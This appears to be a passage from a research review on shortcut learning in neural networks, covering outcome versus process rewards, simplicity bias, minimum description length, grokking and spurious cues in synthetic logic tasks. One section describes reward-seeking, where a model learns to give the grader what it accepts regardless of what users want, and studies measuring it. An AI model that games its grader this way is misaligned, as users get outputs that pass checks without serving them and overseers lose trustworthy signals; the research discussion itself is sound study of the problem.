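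The missing details about training are a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues do not give the training data, the reinforcement-learning algorithm or the source of the step labels, and they report no results for the models before training. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether outcome rewards caused the drop. The original Qwen2.5-7B might have lost just as much, in which case the outcome reward failed to repair an existing weakness. The advantage of process rewards is also hard to interpret. In their discussion, Chen and colleagues describe a process reward that checks each step against the altered rules. If the process-trained models practised on altered rules and the outcome-trained models did not, the difference in training data could also explain the advantage.

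Chen and colleagues also looked for the collapse inside the networks by training probes, small classifiers that read information from each layer's activity. In their dataset, the printed symbol and the operation it stood for varied independently, so "+" might mean multiplication. In the outcome-trained models, the probes identified the symbol almost perfectly from the first layer onwards but stayed near chance on the operation at every layer. In the process-trained models, accuracy on the operation rose in layers 16 to 24. They ran this test once for each model.

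The result for the symbol is unsurprising because the symbol is in the input, so a probe could read it from the early layers of nearly any language model. The result for the operation is more interesting, but it seems to conflict with the main experiment, where the outcome-trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.64% of the altered problems and must have used the altered rule somehow. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in another form, so chance accuracy does not prove that the information is absent. Here too, a baseline from before training would have shown whether outcome rewards removed the information or process rewards added it.

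Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and say the balance between shortcuts and reasoning could differ in models with over 100 billion. They describe their altered rules as artificial, since real shortcuts are often subtler and less clear-cut. Process rewards require a reliable way to check steps, which is expensive to build and may not exist where the correct steps are ambiguous. The theory also depends on shortcuts being easier to learn, and its predictions weaken where a spurious pattern is hard to learn or the true mechanism is simple.

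### When answer-only rewards do teach checking

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) propose a rival theory that starts from similar mathematics but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, they trained language models to judge solutions that other models had written. The judging model writes a chain of thought, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the verdict. Fan and colleagues argue that this reward will still improve the step labels, because a model that checks the steps properly will reach the right verdict more often.

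They derive a lower bound on how much the chain of thought must reveal about the steps. Let F be what the model represents after reading the solution but before writing anything, T its chain of thought, V the true validity of the steps, D the correct verdict and e the model's error rate. H stands for uncertainty in bits, and H_b(e) for the uncertainty of an event with probability e. (The letters differ from theirs, to avoid a clash with the ones above.) Then

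I(T;V | F) ≥ H(D | F) − H_b(e) − H(D | V, F).

Suppose half of the solutions are correct, a first reading doesn't show which, and the validity of the steps determines the verdict. Then H(D | F) is 1 bit and H(D | V, F) is zero. If the model errs 10% of the time, H_b(e) is about 0.47, so its chain of thought must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. Now suppose a surface cue, such as the length of the solution, predicts the correct verdict 95% of the time. H(D | F) falls to about 0.29. A model that follows only the cue errs 5% of the time, so H_b(e) is also about 0.29, and the bound falls to zero.

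This is very close to Chen and colleagues' screening assumption. In both theories, answer-only rewards do not encourage reasoning when a cue in the input predicts the right answer, and Fan and colleagues expect their method to be weaker when such "input-level shortcuts" exist. Fan and colleagues treat these cues as the exception, though, while Chen and colleagues treat them as normal in training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a positive result that also depends on the data, as the rest of its title, "but Only With the Right Data", indicates.

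Another weakness of Fan and colleagues' bound is that it does not require the model to find where the error is. A chain of thought consisting only of the word "wrong" could satisfy it, because a correct verdict is itself information about whether all the steps are valid.

Their experiments are better evidence on that point. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there is none. Training on about 3,200 solutions with only right-or-wrong labels raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, from 60.3 to 85.2. An older 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. On a similar benchmark for agents, where valid steps are a less reliable guide to success, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. So rewarding verdicts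 alone can teach a model to check individual steps, at least in mathematics. It is less certain that this works for a model that writes its own solutions, because such a model can avoid steps altogether, whereas a judge has to assess the steps it receives.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

If shortcuts survive because a cue is reliable, the natural remedy is to train on problems where no single cue is reliable. Chen and colleagues recommend this and call it "Causal Diversity". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides some experimental support. It studied agents that learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, and found that more diverse training environments helped them tell the two apart.

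Training on varied problems removes cues that are specific to one kind of problem, but not cues that all the problems share. In reinforcement learning, the reward is always one such cue. A model might learn to work out what the grader will accept and produce that, whatever the user wanted, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking earns full marks on varied training problems and fails only where the grader's standards differ from the user's wishes, so it fits the definition of a shortcut, with the grader's standards as the cue.

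Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It measures the different training pressures that make a trait spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge.

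An example shows why this might happen. Suppose there is enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. If they are split evenly over 10 environments, each gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough to learn a trick that works only there. With 1,000 environments, each gets 10, which may be too few. A strategy that works everywhere gets practice from all 10,000 attempts in either case.

In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, training in enough different environments can also make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is rare at first.

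Sound reasoning, such as careful algebra, also works across many environments and benefits from practice in all of them. Variety should therefore favour general strategies over narrow tricks, but which general strategy wins depends on what the model tends to try at the start, how much reward each strategy earns, and how well practice in one environment carries over to the next. If the grader is accurate, sound reasoning and reward-seeking may earn exactly the same reward, so the outcome reward would not favour either, just as it did not favour adding over copying the hint.

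The evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader liked. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked answers. The replication did not find the effect. It was a small project on one model, done during a training course, so it cannot show that the original finding was wrong, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or how it was trained.

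## Whether the shortcut is always the simpler solution

Chen and colleagues define reasoning partly in terms of complexity and assume that a shortcut takes far fewer examples to learn. This assumption fits the worksheet, where copying a hint takes less work than adding, but not every case. "Complexity" has at least five meanings in this literature, and which of two solutions is simpler can depend on the meaning used. Some unreliable rules are also harder to learn than the reliable rules they replace.

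### Five meanings of complexity

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a rule down. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, which researchers can only estimate. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a network needs to learn the rule, and Chen and colleagues' optimisation complexity is a measure of this kind. Ease of extraction is how readily a network can pick a feature out of its input. A large, bright object is easier to pick out than a small, faint one, even when the same rule applies to both. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Network size is the minimum number of parameters a network needs to carry out the rule.

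Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, collects several more definitions of simplicity, such as the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, and finds no consensus. Because the measures all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, Paren expects them to agree in most practical cases, except for carefully constructed functions.

Parity can be described briefly but is hard to learn. Suppose the input is a string of 16 bits, and the answer is 1 if eight particular positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, so 14 bits are enough to specify which ones count. A rule that gives each of 40 shades of a colour patch its own arbitrary label of 0 or 1 takes 40 bits to write down, but it is much easier to learn, because 400 examples would show each shade about ten times. Paren trained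 two kinds of network on parity: a multilayer perceptron, which is a plain stack of fully connected layers, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Both learned the 16-bit version reliably from 8,000 examples, but with 2,400 the transformer learned parity only for strings of up to 14 bits.

Parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy. If there are eight such positions, a learner that has found seven still does no better than chance, since the eighth bit can always reverse the answer.

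Two solutions can also be equally simple. In the earlier digit-sum example, a network that reads every 4 as a 3 and adjusts the other digits to match is no simpler than one that reads every digit correctly.

### Evidence that networks favour simple cues

The simplicity bias that Chen and colleagues assume has experimental support. In a well-known study, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small pictures of shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. For instance, every square might be red and every ellipse blue. They then tested the networks on mismatched pictures, such as a blue square, to find out which cue each network had used.

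All three types of network relied mainly on colour. One also picked up scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. To estimate how complex each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network of a given design that could learn the labels from that cue alone. The smallest network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. No network they tried could fully learn orientation, so its figure is above 273,000. By this measure, the order of preference runs from the simplest cue to the most complex.

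They ran a similar test on photographs of faces, where the networks favoured ethnicity over gender, and gender over age. People can therefore have good reason to forbid the use of an easy cue. None of the three cues accounted for the networks' full accuracy, though, so the networks were probably also using something nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the number of parameter settings that produce each rule. If a network has random parameters, the probability that it computes a function f is at most roughly

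2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower this ceiling about a thousandfold. Simple rules therefore fill more of the space that training searches.

The strength of this bias depends on how the network is built. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews experiments that found it in networks of ReLUs, the standard units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. It also describes unusual settings in which the bias breaks down. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) presents a method for finding replacement units that favour more complex functions. These units did better than ReLUs on tables of data and in some cases of shortcut learning, but ReLUs were already close to the best choice for classifying images.

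Which cue is simpler also depends on the form of the input. A pixel's values give its colour directly, but a network has to compare many pixels to work out an object's orientation. If the pictures came as lists of line segments with their angles, orientation might well be the easier cue.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data in which a core cue gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut cue did so less often. They then made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core cue, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. The effect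 grew with the depth of the network, and networks with only linear units showed little of it.

These networks favoured the shortcut because multiplying the cue by 64 made it easier to extract, although the rule for using it was no simpler to describe.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the preference mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, using several approximations. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger aμ, where a is the cue's strength and μ and −μ are its average values in the two classes. Cues that are right 90% and 85% of the time have μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as strong. The theorem gives only the direction of the preference, which could be very slight. It compares the cues using successive derivatives of a measure of sensitivity, and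 the first eight show no difference between the cues.

The effect also appears in more natural images. When Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, it relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classified textures from a few coarse patterns, although the fine detail predicted the labels better. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a simpler spurious cue slows the learning of the core feature, and that networks retain the cue even after they have fully learned the core feature.

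In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images, each a handwritten 0 or 1 joined to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this task and found that the strongest components inside the trained networks do respond to the photograph. Both findings may be right, because a network can represent a feature without using it to answer.

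### Trading complexity against accuracy

A preference for simple rules has to give way at some point, or networks would never learn anything complicated. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when it does. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to somebody who already has the pictures. You could send a rule for working out the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. The minimum description length principle favours the rule that makes the whole message shortest. The part of the cost that differs between rules is

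total cost = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits in the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits each example costs because the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones.

Suppose there are three candidate rules for sorting a collection of photographs into landbirds and waterbirds, with invented numbers for the bits each one needs. The shortcut uses the background, and takes 200 bits to describe plus 0.3 extra bits per photograph. The causal rule uses the bird's build and plumage, and takes 2,000 bits plus 0.05 per photograph. The third rule is specific to this collection. It uses each photographer's signature and the kind of bird that photographer tends to photograph, and takes 10,000 bits with nothing extra per photograph.

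| Photographs (N) | Background: 200 + 0.3N | Bird: 2,000 + 0.05N | Signatures: 10,000 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 10,000 | Background |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 10,000 | Background and bird tie |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 10,000 | Bird |
| 160,000 | 48,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Bird and signatures tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 10,000 | Signatures |

The causal rule needs 1,800 more bits than the background rule but saves 0.25 bits per photograph, so it uses fewer bits in total after 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200 photographs. The signature rule needs another 8,000 bits and saves a further 0.05 per photograph, so it uses the fewest bits after 160,000 photographs. The network would use the bird itself only if the training set had between 7,200 and 160,000 photographs.

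The unreliable signature rule is the simpler one at 7,200 photographs, as Chen and colleagues would expect, but the more complex one at 160,000. It is still a shortcut in the larger set, because it fails on pictures by anyone new. A preference for simple rules protects the network from it in this case, and Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can therefore make a model more robust.

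They tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape.

The other experiment added a more complex cue. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. They split the pictures into two equal groups. In one, green meant a small digit and red a large one, and in the other the colours meant the opposite, so colour alone was useless. A strip of pixels along the edge, which they call a watermark, revealed the group, but each group had 50 different watermarks, and a network had to memorise all 100 to use this cue. The colours were matched to the labels after flipping, so watermark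 and colour together always gave the label, even when it was wrong. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark when they had more.

The experimenters measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it among the test pictures and recording how far accuracy fell. They then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. The dataset sizes at which the formula predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched.

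Part of this agreement comes from how Marty and colleagues measured description length. For each feature, they trained similar networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra bits the networks needed for new examples before they had finished learning. If the extra bits fall in a straight line from 1 per example to 0 over 400 examples, the total is 200 bits. By this measure, a rule with a short description is one that a network learns quickly. The experiment still tests whether the formula correctly weighs speed of learning against accuracy, but it does not show that networks tend to learn rules that are short in some sense independent of learning. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and they moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

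### When more data removes a shortcut

Chen and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not fix shortcut learning, while Marty and colleagues predict that enough data will eliminate a simple shortcut. The formula helps to reconcile these claims, since which one holds depends on whether the shortcut ever gives wrong answers on the training data.

Suppose the shortcut still takes 200 bits and the causal rule 2,000, but both are now always right on the training distribution. Neither costs anything extra per example, so the shortcut stays 1,800 bits cheaper whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. This is Chen and colleagues' screening assumption in its exact form. (The shortcut wins here only because it is shorter. If the causal rule had the shorter description, it would win at every size.)

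Now suppose the question has two possible answers and the shortcut gives the wrong one in 1% of training examples. Encoding the answers with a rule that uses only the shortcut then takes about 0.08 extra bits per example, and the causal rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 22,000 examples. If the shortcut is wrong 25% of the time, the extra length is about 0.81 bits per example, and the causal rule gives the shorter description after about 2,200 examples. Collecting more of the same data therefore helps only if the shortcut fails in some of those examples.

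This assumes that training finds the simplest rule, but it may not do so in the time available. Paren trained transformers for 10,000 updates on an 18-bit parity rule. With 8,000 examples, they reached 75.7% accuracy on new cases. With 80,000, they could not fit the training set in that time and reached only 50.1% on new cases, which is chance. When the number of updates rose in proportion to the data, 80,000 examples gave perfect accuracy.

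Paren also combined one complex cue that was always right with five simple cues that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both perceptrons and transformers mostly failed to use the complex cue when it was the parity of ten or more bits, although they had learned 16-bit parity from the same number of examples when it was the only cue. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) exploited a related weakness, using transformers' bias towards simple functions to trap them in a wrong solution on data with noisy inputs.

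### Shortcuts that save steps

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" differently, to mean a method that takes fewer steps. An automaton reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. A light switch is a simple example. Each symbol is "flip" or "leave", and the light's final state depends on whether the number of flips is odd. The obvious method updates the state once per symbol, so a sequence of length T takes T steps.

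A transformer can use far fewer steps, because each layer processes all the positions at once. Two flips in a row have the same effect as "leave", so the network can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight symbols take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with about log T layers can exactly reproduce any automaton with a finite number of states on every sequence up to length T. For the light switch, one layer is enough, because it can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd.

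"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length T. Such a solution need not rely on any spurious correlation, and the shortcuts constructed in the paper's proofs give the correct answer on every input up to the chosen length.

The light switch also shows how two measures of complexity can conflict, since counting is simpler than the step-by-step method in serial depth but more complex in description length. The step-by-step method takes 100 steps for 100 symbols, but it requires only four facts, one for each combination of state and symbol, and works for sequences of any length. The counting method takes one layer, but a network built from ordinary units has to encode whether each count from 0 to 100 is odd, which is 101 facts.

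Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But the trained networks did badly on longer sequences, and on light-switch sequences with unusually many or few flips. In 100 random symbols the number of flips is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that counts flips was trained on almost no examples with a count of 90. Recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time, kept perfect accuracy on these tests, as did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states.

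Liu and colleagues conclude that the kind of shortcut they study, when only partly learned, can become a shortcut in the usual statistical sense. Their light-switch example does not quite fit the definition used here, because the number of flips always determines the answer. The network has just not learned the answer for some counts. Failure on long sequences therefore does not by itself show that a network relies on a spurious cue.

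### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues described a pattern they called grokking, in which a network gets its training questions right long before it can answer new ones. It is easiest to see in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. A network trained on half of all the possible questions soon answers nearly all of that half correctly, but does badly on the other half. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen half rises.

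The memorised answers are an example of overfitting, but they are relevant here because the network learns the unreliable solution first, even though it may well be the more complex one. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied division modulo a prime number. With the prime 113 there are 12,656 questions, half of which are used for training. Memorising that half takes about 43,000 bits, at about 6.8 bits per answer, whereas a person can state the general method in a sentence or two. The smallest networks that answered both the training questions and new ones almost perfectly had slightly fewer parameters than Song and Ye estimated a network would need to memorise the training answers. Training can therefore find a solution more compact than the raw data. Similarly, a network that does arithmetic with many separate heuristics might need a longer description than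 one that uses a single general method.

Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the general solution is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn, which would explain why it appears late. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers a mathematical basis for this in two-layer networks. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports that measures of complexity fall as a network begins to generalise, which also suggests that the memorising phase is more complex.

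Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorising and learning the general method. They measured how long networks took to memorise random answers, which have no pattern to find, and how long they took to learn division. Memorising is fast when the data fill only a small part of the network's capacity. By their fitted formula, it takes about 37 passes through data that fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 passes through data that fill half. Small networks therefore memorise so slowly that they learn the general method first and show no delay, even when they have room to store every answer. Large networks memorise first and learn the general method later, which is grokking. The network size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, but was consistently somewhat off.

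More data also speeds up the change to the general solution. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the time to grok fell roughly with the square of the amount of data, so doubling the data cut it to about a quarter. Doubling the network's width reduced it only by a factor of about 1.2, though that estimate rests on three widths. The two-part cost would suggest that more data has this effect, because each new question adds to what the network must memorise but doesn't make a general rule more complex.

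### Short descriptions and unfamiliar problems

A short rule that fits a lot of data will probably also work on more data of the same kind. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a standard version of this result. Suppose a rule with a description of L bits gets all n training examples right. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

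(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Suppose a causal rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and a shortcut takes 200, both are correct on all 100,000 training examples, and δ is 0.01. The error rate is then guaranteed to be at most 1.4% for the causal rule and 0.14% for the shortcut. The shortcut has the better guarantee because it is shorter. Both guarantees cover only new examples from the training distribution.

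Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on all the training inputs and has a shorter description. By this definition a shortcut is always simpler than the intended rule, so the watermark rule would not count as one. Their example is recognising strings that consist of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two may be shorter than the general rule, but it fails on every longer string that qualifies.

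Yang and colleagues mainly study language models that split a problem into subproblems. An ordinary chain of thought keeps all earlier work in context at every step. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. They prove that this restriction brings little advantage on problems from the training distribution, because a model with the full context can imitate the recursive one with little overhead.

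The difference can be large on unfamiliar problems. Suppose the right next step depends only on the current subproblem, but a model that reads the whole context has found a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. If the model's rule also gave the right answer to every training subproblem on its own, it would be a fitting rule that reads only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than all such rules. So the model must answer at least one training subproblem correctly in its original context and wrongly when it appears alone, which means its rule depends on irrelevant text.

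The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to train on each subproblem both on its own and in context. No rule that fits such data can be shorter in this way. The model might still learn a rule that depends on the context, but that rule would no longer have the advantage of a shorter description.

Yang and colleagues trained a chain-of-thought model and a recursive model to evaluate nested expressions with answers from 0 to 9. On problems no longer than those in training, both were at least 99.6% accurate. When the written working was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%. At more than five times the limit, the chain-of-thought model was 9.7% accurate and the recursive model 76.4%.

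Length alone could explain part of that gap, so they also planted cues. In one case, a value deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training. When the two no longer matched, the chain-of-thought model was right 7.0% of the time and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the value, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such cues, the chain-of-thought model gave the answer the cue suggested 69.7% to 99.3% of the time.

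These errors clearly come from the cues, but they are weaker evidence that the model learned the cues because their descriptions were short. Accuracy and the rate of following a cue do not measure the length of a rule, and some of the planted cues were weighted combinations of several values, which may not be much simpler than evaluating the expression. The recursive model's advantage also depends on somebody knowing in advance which parts of the working are relevant to each step. This is easy to specify for nested expressions, but not for many of the problems people give to language models.

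## Training experiments with known shortcuts

Yang and colleagues could tell that their chain-of-thought model was following a cue because they had planted it. Like theirs, many studies of shortcuts use problems generated by a program, so the researchers know the correct way to solve them and can measure how well any other property of a problem predicts the answer. They can also remove a cue from the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses synthetic tasks because researchers know their structure exactly and can manipulate it.

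Generated data can also contain cues that nobody planted.

### A logic task with an unplanned cue

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on small logic problems. Each problem gives some facts, some if-then rules and a query, as in this example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rule 1: If kind and tired, then quiet.
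- Rule 2: If quiet, then polite.
- Query: Is Alice polite?

Forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until the query appears or nothing new follows. In the example, rule 1 gives "quiet" and rule 2 then gives "polite", so the answer is true after two steps. If rule 1 had required Alice to be kind and brave, neither rule would apply and the answer would be false, because anything without a proof counts as false. The actual problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and take up to six steps. Knowledge of the world doesn't help, because the adjectives have no meaning in the task.

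Zhang and colleagues first proved that a BERT model with n layers can solve every problem that takes at most n − 2 steps, given the right parameters. The first layer puts the text into a usable form, and later layers each carry out one step of forward chaining. They wrote out such parameters for the standard version of BERT, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps. So if training fails to find a correct solution to these problems, the cause is not the model's size.

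"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" generates training data in two ways. The "rule-priority" method draws facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. The "label-priority" method first sets which adjectives are true and then draws rules consistent with them. Both methods can produce every problem in the task, and differ only in how often they produce each one. A network that had learned forward chaining would do well on data from either method.

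| Training data | Test data | 0 steps (%) | 2 steps (%) | 4 steps (%) | 6 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

After training on both kinds of data, the network scored at least 95.6% on new problems of each kind. Its score still fell to 55.2% on six-step problems generated by a slightly altered label-priority method, which tends to create more alternative proofs.

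Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. It clearly had not learned all of forward chaining, but the network trained on rule-priority data may have learned the first steps and guessed after that, since it scored over 99% on label-priority problems of up to two steps.

One cue the model used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a query is more likely to have a proof when the problem contains more rules. In the rule-priority data, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. This correlation comes from logic rather than careless data generation, and it also appears in the label-priority data, though with a different pattern. Adding facts has the same effect as adding rules. Rules with more conditions apply less often, so a high average number of conditions suggests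 that the answer is false.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT relied on the number of rules by making a balanced version of the rule-priority data. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until half of the answers were true and half false. The network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on ordinary six-step problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on the original data.

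They say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop from 95.5% to 88.3%, which is a little too strong. The network trained on balanced data also did worse on balanced problems (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably slightly harder in themselves. That might account for 2.6 of the 7.2 points, but not for most of the drop.

Removing cues by discarding data soon leaves very little of it. If a share p of the problems with some property are true, keeping equal numbers of true and false ones leaves only a share 2(1 − p) of them. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so researchers have to generate about 5.5 times as many to end up with the same number. If the average length of the rules also falls in a certain narrow range, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and the factor is about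 56. The list of such properties has no obvious end, and a network could combine them in ways that nobody thinks to check.

### Paired problems with opposite answers

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses the same task but removes cues more efficiently. It pairs each problem with one that has the opposite answer and nearly the same surface statistics, rather than discarding problems. In the example about Alice, changing "If kind and tired, then quiet" to "If kind and brave, then quiet" reverses the answer without changing the number of facts or rules, or the length of any rule.

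Their method, r2, automates this. To make a true query false, it removes rules or facts until no proof remains, usually replacing each one it removes. A replacement rule has the same conclusion as the old one, but its conditions do not restore the proof. To make a false query true, r2 adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

In the original rule-priority data, the number of rules had a correlation of 0.277 with the answer, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partners had similar numbers of rules to the original problems but opposite answers, so their correlation was −0.247. The two correlations nearly cancel in the combined data, leaving 0.019. The correlation between the answer and the number of times the query appears in the problem fell from 0.431 to 0.078.

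Some cues weakened less than others. The correlation for the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion fell from 0.486 to 0.131. Even a cue with a correlation near zero may still be useful. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network that could tell the original problems from the altered ones could treat a large number of rules as a sign of "true" in the first group and "false" in the second.

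Vompa and Tammet also found a cue in how earlier researchers had balanced their data. For false queries, those researchers had measured a problem's depth by searching backwards from the query. Forward chaining on the same problems tended to finish early, so a short forward search suggested that the answer was false. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward depth instead.

Other generators use simpler precautions. The one in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses random strings as predicates, reassigns names for every problem and shuffles the order of the statements. It makes a statement unprovable by corrupting a randomly chosen axiom from its proof. Random names and shuffling remove cues from wording and position, but they would not have removed the rule-count cue in BERT's training data, because they don't change the number of rules in a problem.

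Vompa and Tammet made two other changes to training. Their networks were small decoder-only transformers, in which each symbol can normally draw only on the symbols before it. The first change, which they call a bidirectional prefix mask, lets every symbol in the problem draw on every other, so the order of the rules matters less. The second, the "corrective objective", trains one network both to answer directly and to write out the forward-chaining steps before answering. The two outputs depend on the same parameters, but neither can draw on the other, so the direct answer cannot copy from the written steps.

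The next table gives the accuracy of direct answers from eight-layer networks trained on rule-priority data. The test problems take at most six steps.

| Paired problems | Bidirectional mask | Corrective objective | Rule-priority test (%) | Label-priority test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| No | Yes | No | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.6 | 66.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 55.7 | 58.2 |
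| Yes | Yes | No | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 93.0 | 77.7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 98.4 | 85.7 |

In the fourth row, with paired problems and neither of the other changes, accuracy on the training distribution fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, close to chance. With the cues removed, the network learned almost nothing rather than learning to reason, presumably because the cues had been the only thing it could easily learn from. So a shortcut can hide the fact that a network is unable to learn the real method from its training.

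Vompa and Tammet compared the average accuracy of networks with and without each change, including another set of networks with extra feed-forward layers. On label-priority problems of up to six steps, the corrective objective added 18.9 points to direct accuracy and the bidirectional mask added 8.4. Paired problems added 7.1 points when combined with the corrective objective but made no clear difference (−0.6) without it. For answers given after a chain of thought, the mask added 6.0 points and paired problems added 3.7, while the corrective objective had no clear effect. The extra feed-forward layers gave no consistent benefit.

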